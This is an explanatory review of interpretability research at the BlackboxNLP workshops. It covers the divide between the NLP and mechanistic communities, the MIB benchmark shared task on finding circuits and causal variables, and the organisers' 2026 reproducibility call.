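The narrow technical meaning is the most useful for describing research, since a reader can check whether a study intervened on the model. The cultural meanings depend more on who did the work, but they help explain how the word spread. Saphra and Wiegreffe give a history of two groups that hardly knew each other.

One group of interpretability researchers came out of natural language processing (NLP) and had been analysing language models since about 2016, with BlackboxNLP as its main workshop. The other, the mechanistic group, began with Olah's work on vision models and turned to language in 2021. Many of its members came from outside NLP, often because they worried that advanced AI could threaten humanity's survival. Until mid-2023 they mostly shared results on blogs, forums and chat servers, and some argued against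 publishing at all because doing so might speed up the development of dangerous AI. So each group missed much of the other's work. When mechanistic researchers began publishing at conferences, NLP researchers complained on social media that the newcomers were reinventing known methods. The panel in Singapore was an attempt to bring the groups together, and the panellists discussed this divide.

Saphra and Wiegreffe point to money and social standing as reasons language-processing researchers took up the label "mechanistic". Charities associated with effective altruism had given millions in grants for mechanistic interpretability, and students were keen to work on it. A researcher who adopted the word could expect more attention and perhaps more funding. This explanation is plausible, but the evidence shows only that the incentives existed, not how many people responded to them. Some researchers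 took up the label simply because they were already doing causal work that fits its narrow technical meaning.

The Miami papers show signs of both. The two probing studies that mention "mechanisms" use the word in its broad technical sense. But Amirzadeh, Alishahi (a co-founder of BlackboxNLP) and Mohebbi used a variant of activation patching to study a traditional question of grammar, how a model chooses a pronoun when several words in the text indicate the gender. BERT gave most weight to the first such word and GPT-2 to the last. The mechanistic community was influenced in turn. Its attribution patching uses gradients, as do many of the saliency methods from which Olah had distinguished circuits.

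In their Miami talk, Saphra and Wiegreffe said that members of the mechanistic community "rarely attend" BlackboxNLP, despite outreach. The author lists suggest that they did at least submit papers. Nanda co-wrote the papers on sentiment, copy suppression and Gemma Scope. Arthur Conmy co-wrote two of these and the attribution patching paper, and Can Rager co-wrote the attribution patching paper and the one by Janiak and colleagues. Together, the three contributed to five of the ten papers that meet the counting rule.

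A paper's authors may not all have attended, since one of them can present it for the whole team. Five papers are also a small part of what the community produced in a year. The speakers also asked for a show of hands from each community, which would have been a better test, but the result is not in their slides.

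## The 2025 edition in Suzhou: a shared task on locating circuits and causal variables

The eighth BlackboxNLP took place in Suzhou, China, on 9 November 2025, according to its proceedings (BlackboxNLP, 2025), though an early web page for the shared task gives the date as 10 November. The organisers received 99 submissions, 50% more than in Singapore, and accepted 28 full papers, 26 extended abstracts and three reports on the shared task. The invited speakers were Quanshi Zhang and Verna Dankers. The programme also includes an untitled 45-minute panel, probably the "shared task roundtable" that the organisers promise in their preface.

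One of the three contributed talks introduced Circuit-Tracer, an open-source library by Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues. Most of the circuits described so far consist of attention heads, but Circuit-Tracer links learned features in a graph that traces how each feature and the output came about. The library can find such a circuit, display it and test it by intervention, which previously required several tools. Its developers tested it on models with up to 14 billion parameters, more than a hundred times the size of GPT-2 small.

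Judging by the titles and abstracts in the proceedings of BlackboxNLP (2025), 12 of the 28 full papers (43%) meet the counting rule, compared with 29% in Miami and 10% in Singapore. Five would count by title alone, one more than in 2024. One of the twelve, in which Takahashi and colleagues studied what else changes when someone edits a single fact in a model, is borderline because its abstract mentions only the "mechanisms of side effects". The rule also misses a paper by Xie and colleagues, who changed neurons to control which language a model writes in. Including it would bring the total to 13. These figures leave out the three shared-task reports and the organisers' summary of them, because the organisers chose their subject. All four meet the rule, so including them with the original twelve would give 16 of 32.

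Several of these papers put the methods to practical use, with mixed results. Frikha and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder to find and suppress features linked to personal information. This cut the leakage of email addresses from 5.15% to zero, while the models kept over 99.4% of their usefulness. Du and colleagues adjusted 50 neurons to push a model towards a chosen answer to addition problems, and succeeded over 80% of the time for the units digit and nearly 70% for the tens digit. Xie and colleagues' intervention reduced output in the wrong language by only 0.83% on average. Each team used a different task and measure of success, so these numbers don't show which method works best.

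### A common test for interpretability methods

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, proposed the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB) to make such comparisons possible. It has one track for methods that find circuits and another for methods that find causal variables, such as the carry in a sum. The organisers of BlackboxNLP used it for the shared task. Arad and colleagues describe four tasks common to both tracks:

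- Indirect objects: the Mary and John task.
- Arithmetic: adding and subtracting numbers of up to two digits.
- Multiple choice: questions such as "A box is brown. What color is a box?" with four lettered options. The question contains the answer, so the model only has to pick the right letter.
- Science: multiple-choice questions at grade-school level, in an easy and a harder set.

The variable track adds a task that involves recalling a city's country, continent or language. The four models are GPT-2 small, Qwen-2.5 with 0.5 billion parameters, Gemma 2 with 2 billion and Llama 3.1 with 8 billion. MIB uses a model on a task only if it gets at least 75% of the answers right, since a model that fails the task has no working mechanism to find.

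Entrants could develop their methods on public data. Each team then uploaded its circuits or its trained featurizer (a function that maps an activation into a space where a concept can be isolated and changed), which the organisers ran and scored on a private test set. For the Mary and John task, the private sentences use names and objects that never occur in the public data, so a method cannot succeed by fitting particular words. MIB also fixes the altered sentence paired with each example, which determines the values that every method patches in. The multiple-choice task is much smaller than the others, with only 50 private questions against 1,000 for the Mary and John task, so small differences in score on it mean little.

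### Scoring a circuit

To score a circuit, MIB patches everything outside it with values from the altered sentence and measures how much of the model's behaviour survives:

*f* = (*m*(*C*) − *m*(∅)) / (*m*(*N*) − *m*(∅))

Here *m* is the logit difference between the right answer and the answer that would be right for the altered sentence. *C* is the circuit, *N* is the full model, and ∅ is the empty circuit, in which every component is patched. Suppose the full model has a logit difference of 4 and the empty circuit has 1. A circuit that reaches 3.25 then has a faithfulness of (3.25 − 1) / (4 − 1) = 0.75, and one that reaches 5.5 has a faithfulness of 1.5.

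A score above 1 is possible because some components make the model less likely to give the right answer. The copy suppression head in GPT-2 small, for instance, makes "Mary" less likely, so a circuit without it favours "Mary" more strongly than the full model does. MIB has two measures because this result is good for some purposes and not for others.

Both metrics use nine circuits of increasing size, which contain at most 0.1%, 0.2%, 0.5%, 1%, 2%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of the model's edges. The circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under the curve of faithfulness against circuit size, and higher is better. The circuit-model distance (CMD) is the area between that curve and a faithfulness of 1, so a perfect score is 0. If one method's circuits have a faithfulness of 1.5 at every size and another's have 0.75, the first method has the better CPR (1.5 against 0.75) but the worse CMD (0.5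 against 0.25).

Arad and colleagues recommend CPR for finding the parts that help a model do a task well, and CMD for explaining everything the model does, including its mistakes, which is closer to what most people would mean by an explanation. Both measures give a lot of weight to large circuits, because the range from 20% to 50% of the edges is wider than the range below 20%. A circuit with a fifth of a model's edges may be faithful, but nobody could interpret it the way Wang and colleagues interpreted their circuit of 26 heads.

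### Three attempts at better circuits

The main baseline in this track, EAP-IG-inputs, comes from *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024). Ordinary attribution patching uses a single gradient, while EAP-IG-inputs moves the input embeddings gradually from one sentence to the other and averages the gradients at several points along the way. This handles nonlinear changes in the output better. It needs a few more passes through the model but still scores all the edges together.

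EAP-IG-inputs can beat the exact method it approximates. On the Mary and John task in Qwen, it scored a CPR of 1.63, compared with 1.21 for patching each edge separately. Exact patching measures the effect of one edge while all the others stay intact, which may be a poor guide to which edges work well together once most of the model is removed.

Mondorf, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, combined several methods, on the theory that each is biased towards different parts of a model. They tried three combinations:

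- The parallel version averages the edge scores from three kinds of attribution patching. Taking the highest or lowest of the three scores worked less well.
- The sequential version uses the scores from EAP-IG-inputs as a starting point for edge pruning, a slower method. Edge pruning learns a number between 0 and 1 for each edge, which sets how much of the edge's original value to keep and how much to replace with the patched one.
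- The hybrid averages all four sets of scores.

The hybrid did best overall. The parallel version scored a CPR of only 0.79 on multiple choice in Qwen, where EAP-IG-inputs alone scored 1.16. The other two methods it averaged were weak there, at 0.85 and 0.77, so averaging is only safe if most of the methods are good.

In *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025) kept the baseline's edge scores but changed how to choose edges from them. They noticed that some edges help on one sample of the data and hurt on another. On the Mary and John task, the effects of 9.1% of the edges they examined in GPT-2 small changed sign across ten samples. Their first change was to score every edge on ten random resamples of the training data and keep only those whose effect was reliably positive or reliably negative.

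Their second change reserves part of the circuit for helpful edges. When the aim is a low CMD, the usual procedure ranks edges by the size of their effect, ignoring its sign, so it can include too many harmful ones. With a budget of 100 edges and a ratio of 0.6, the new procedure takes the 60 most helpful edges first, then chooses the other 40 by effect size alone.

The third change replaces the usual greedy search, which works backwards from the output and adds the best available edge at each step. Nikankin and colleagues instead used integer linear programming to look for the connected set of edges with the highest total score. The sets it found had much higher totals but were hardly more faithful, which suggests that the edge scores limit progress more than the search does. On the public test sets, their chosen combinations beat the greedy baseline for four of six model-task pairs on each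 measure, mostly by small margins.

Brunello, Cerutti and colleagues (2025), in *IPE*, scored whole paths from the input to the output. If a researcher patches the edge from component A to component B, B's output changes, and the change spreads to every later component that reads from B. The score for one edge therefore mixes the effects of many routes. To isolate the path A → B → C → output, Brunello and colleagues work as follows:

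1. Compute how A's output changes when A receives the altered input.
2. Add only that change to B's normal input, run B again, and record how B's output changes.
3. Add only B's change to C's normal input, and do the same for C.
4. Add C's change to the final state of the model and read off the effect on the answer.

Everything outside the path stays fixed. The number of paths grows exponentially with the model's depth, so the search starts at the output and extends a path backwards only while its effect remains above a threshold. MIB accepts scores for edges but not for paths, so each edge's score is the sum of the scores of all paths through it.

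The table gives the results for the three pairs of model and task that all three teams entered. "Random" means choosing edges at random.

| Method | GPT-2, Mary and John: CPR / CMD | Qwen, Mary and John: CPR / CMD | Qwen, multiple choice: CPR / CMD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.25 / 0.75 | 0.28 / 0.72 | 0.27 / 0.73 |
| EAP-IG-inputs | 1.85 / 0.03 | 1.63 / 0.02 | 1.16 / 0.08 |
| Hybrid ensemble | 2.43 / 0.03 | 1.88 / 0.02 | 1.19 / 0.04 |
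| Edge selection | 1.89 / 0.02 | 1.71 / 0.01 | 1.04 / 0.08 |
| Path scoring | 2.24 / 0.02 | 0.35 / 0.57 | 0.45 / 0.54 |

The hybrid ensemble's rise from 1.85 to 2.43 on GPT-2 is the largest gain over the baseline here. The baseline row needs care because its figures match Mondorf and colleagues' figures for the public test set. For the private set they report a baseline CPR of 1.89, which makes the gain only slightly smaller. But they also report an average baseline CMD of 0.03 on the private set, the same as the hybrid's. So the ensemble found circuits that do the task better than the full model, but they were no closer to the full model's behavior than the baseline's were.

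Path scoring did well on GPT-2 but only slightly better than chance on Qwen. Brunello and colleagues suspect that their search found too few edges in Qwen, which has many more layers. On GPT-2, path scoring had one of the best scores even though it recovered only 47.6% of the edges in the hand-made Mary and John circuit, along with 97.5% of the components. This is a reason to be wary of judging circuits by their overlap with a known answer, the method Syed and colleagues used in Miami.

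Edge selection did especially badly on multiple choice in Llama, where its CMD was 0.45, compared with 0.09 for plain attribution patching and 0.14 for EAP-IG-inputs. On CPR, it beat both in the same test. The filter for unstable edges may be the cause of the poor CMD. In Nikankin and colleagues' validation tests, the filter alone raised CMD from 0.14 to 0.33 on the same task in Qwen, but they do not discuss Llama, so this is a guess.

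### Finding a variable inside an activation

The second track is about locating where a model keeps a particular variable. The interchange interventions described earlier swap a whole activation, which works only if the activation holds nothing else important. Distributed alignment search (DAS) looks for the part of the activation that carries the variable, even if that part is spread over many neurons. *MIB* (2025) describes how DAS rotates the activation into new coordinates and assigns the variable to the first *k* of them.

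A two-neuron activation with *k* = 1 illustrates the swap. Suppose DAS has learned the direction (0.6, 0.8). For the sum 12 + 9, the activation is (3, 1), and its coordinate along that direction is 3 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2.6. For 11 + 3, the activation is (1, 3), with a coordinate of 3.0. The swap raises the coordinate for 12 + 9 from 2.6 to 3.0 without changing the component perpendicular to the direction, so the new activation is (3, 1) + 0.4 × (0.6, 0.8) = (3.24, 1.32). If the direction encodes the carry, the network should continue from this activation and answer 11 instead of 21.

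DAS finds the direction by training. It starts with a guess, makes the swap, compares the network's answer with the causal model's prediction, and adjusts the direction to reduce the error. The network's weights stay fixed. As with other interchange interventions, the score is the percentage of matching answers.

DAS was the best baseline overall, but the result for sparse autoencoders matters more for the research presented in Miami. Mueller and colleagues found that selecting sparse autoencoder features worked no better than selecting individual neurons with the same method. In the results that Arad and colleagues print, the features had lower average accuracy than neurons in all 12 comparisons, although often by only a few points. For the continent of a city in Llama, for example, neurons reached 68%, features 64% and DAS 75%.

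This is a seriously disappointing result for a method meant to separate concepts that neurons mix together, but its scope is fairly narrow. The test starts from a concept the researcher already has in mind, with labelled examples, which suits a supervised method like DAS. Sparse autoencoders could still be useful for discovering concepts that nobody thought to look for, which MIB does not measure. Progress on measuring this is slower, though Gulko and colleagues presented a benchmark in Suzhou that rates how interpretable the features are without using another language model as a judge.

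### Non-linear featurizers and the objection to them

Only one team, Hirlimann and colleagues, entered the variable track. They extended DAS in two ways, which Arad and colleagues summarise. The simpler, orthogonal version passes the features through tanh, a function that maps every number to a value between −1 and 1. The non-linear version first passes them through a small neural network that can combine features in more complicated ways. It uses this network only during training.

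On the cities task with Llama, the orthogonal version raised average accuracy from 75% to 84% for the continent, from 58% to 70% for the country and from 63% to 72% for the language. The non-linear version did about equally well. Gains on multiple choice were smaller, and the largest was from 77% to 81%, for the order of the options in Llama. For the carry variable in Llama's arithmetic, the orthogonal version scored 53%, compared with 54% for ordinary DAS.

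Higher accuracy is good evidence only if the featurizer finds a variable that the network already has. Sutter and colleagues argued in 2025 that a sufficiently flexible featurizer can find almost any variable, including ones the network lacks. For example, suppose an activation holds the units digits of 12 + 9, which are 2 and 9, and the network never computes a separate carry from them. A flexible featurizer could compute the carry itself and, to change it from 1 to 0, replace the 2 and 9 with 0 and 1. The network would then add 10 and 1 and answer 11, as the causal model predicts, although only the featurizer computed a carry.

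This is the old worry that a probe may learn a property itself rather than detect it in the network. Intervening on the network does not remove this problem if the intervention method can also do the computation. Ordinary DAS is less prone to it because a rotation can compute very little by itself.

Arad and colleagues accept the objection and write that researchers need further controls before treating the learned features as variables the model really uses. The results so far are inconclusive. The simple version did about as well as the flexible one, so most of the gain probably did not come from the extra flexibility. But Hirlimann and colleagues did not enter the flexible version for arithmetic, where a sudden success on the carry would have been suspicious. Also in Suzhou, Kirch and colleagues found that non-linear probes gave better control than linear ones over whether a model complied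 with a harmful request. This is some evidence that models store useful information in non-linear form, so it would be a mistake to rule out non-linear methods altogether.

### How far the comparison goes

The shared task produced a usable ranking in only a few cases. Four teams took part, but two had nearly the same members, since eight of the ensemble paper's nine authors also worked on the extensions of DAS. Dana Arad and Yonatan Belinkov, who helped organise the competition, also co-wrote the edge selection entry. The private test set and public scoring limit the advantage this could have given them, but the result would have been more convincing if it had come from an outside team.

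Most of the possible comparisons are missing because the rules in BlackboxNLP's *Shared Task* (2025) did not require teams to enter every model and task. The ensembles and path scoring have results for only three of the 11 model-task pairs in the circuit track, all on the two smallest models, so there is no evidence about how they would do on Llama. No team tried to locate variables in the Mary and John task or the science questions. The organisers also did not compare running times, which matter in practice because edge pruning needs a training run for every task, and Nikankin and colleagues report that integer programming scales poorly to larger models.

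The organisers kept the MIB leaderboard open for new entries after the workshop. For the next edition, scheduled for 28 October 2026 in Budapest (BlackboxNLP, 2026), they moved from new methods to a reproducibility challenge. BlackboxNLP's *Call for Papers* (2026) invites papers of up to six pages that repeat a well-known finding and test how well it holds up. The call refers to recent work in which popular methods gave plausible explanations even of networks with random weights, and to findings about BERT and GPT-2 that may hold only for particular models or datasets. The organisers ask for random baselines, effect sizes, and tests on models and data that the original studies did not use. They acknowledge that such work is usually hard to publish.
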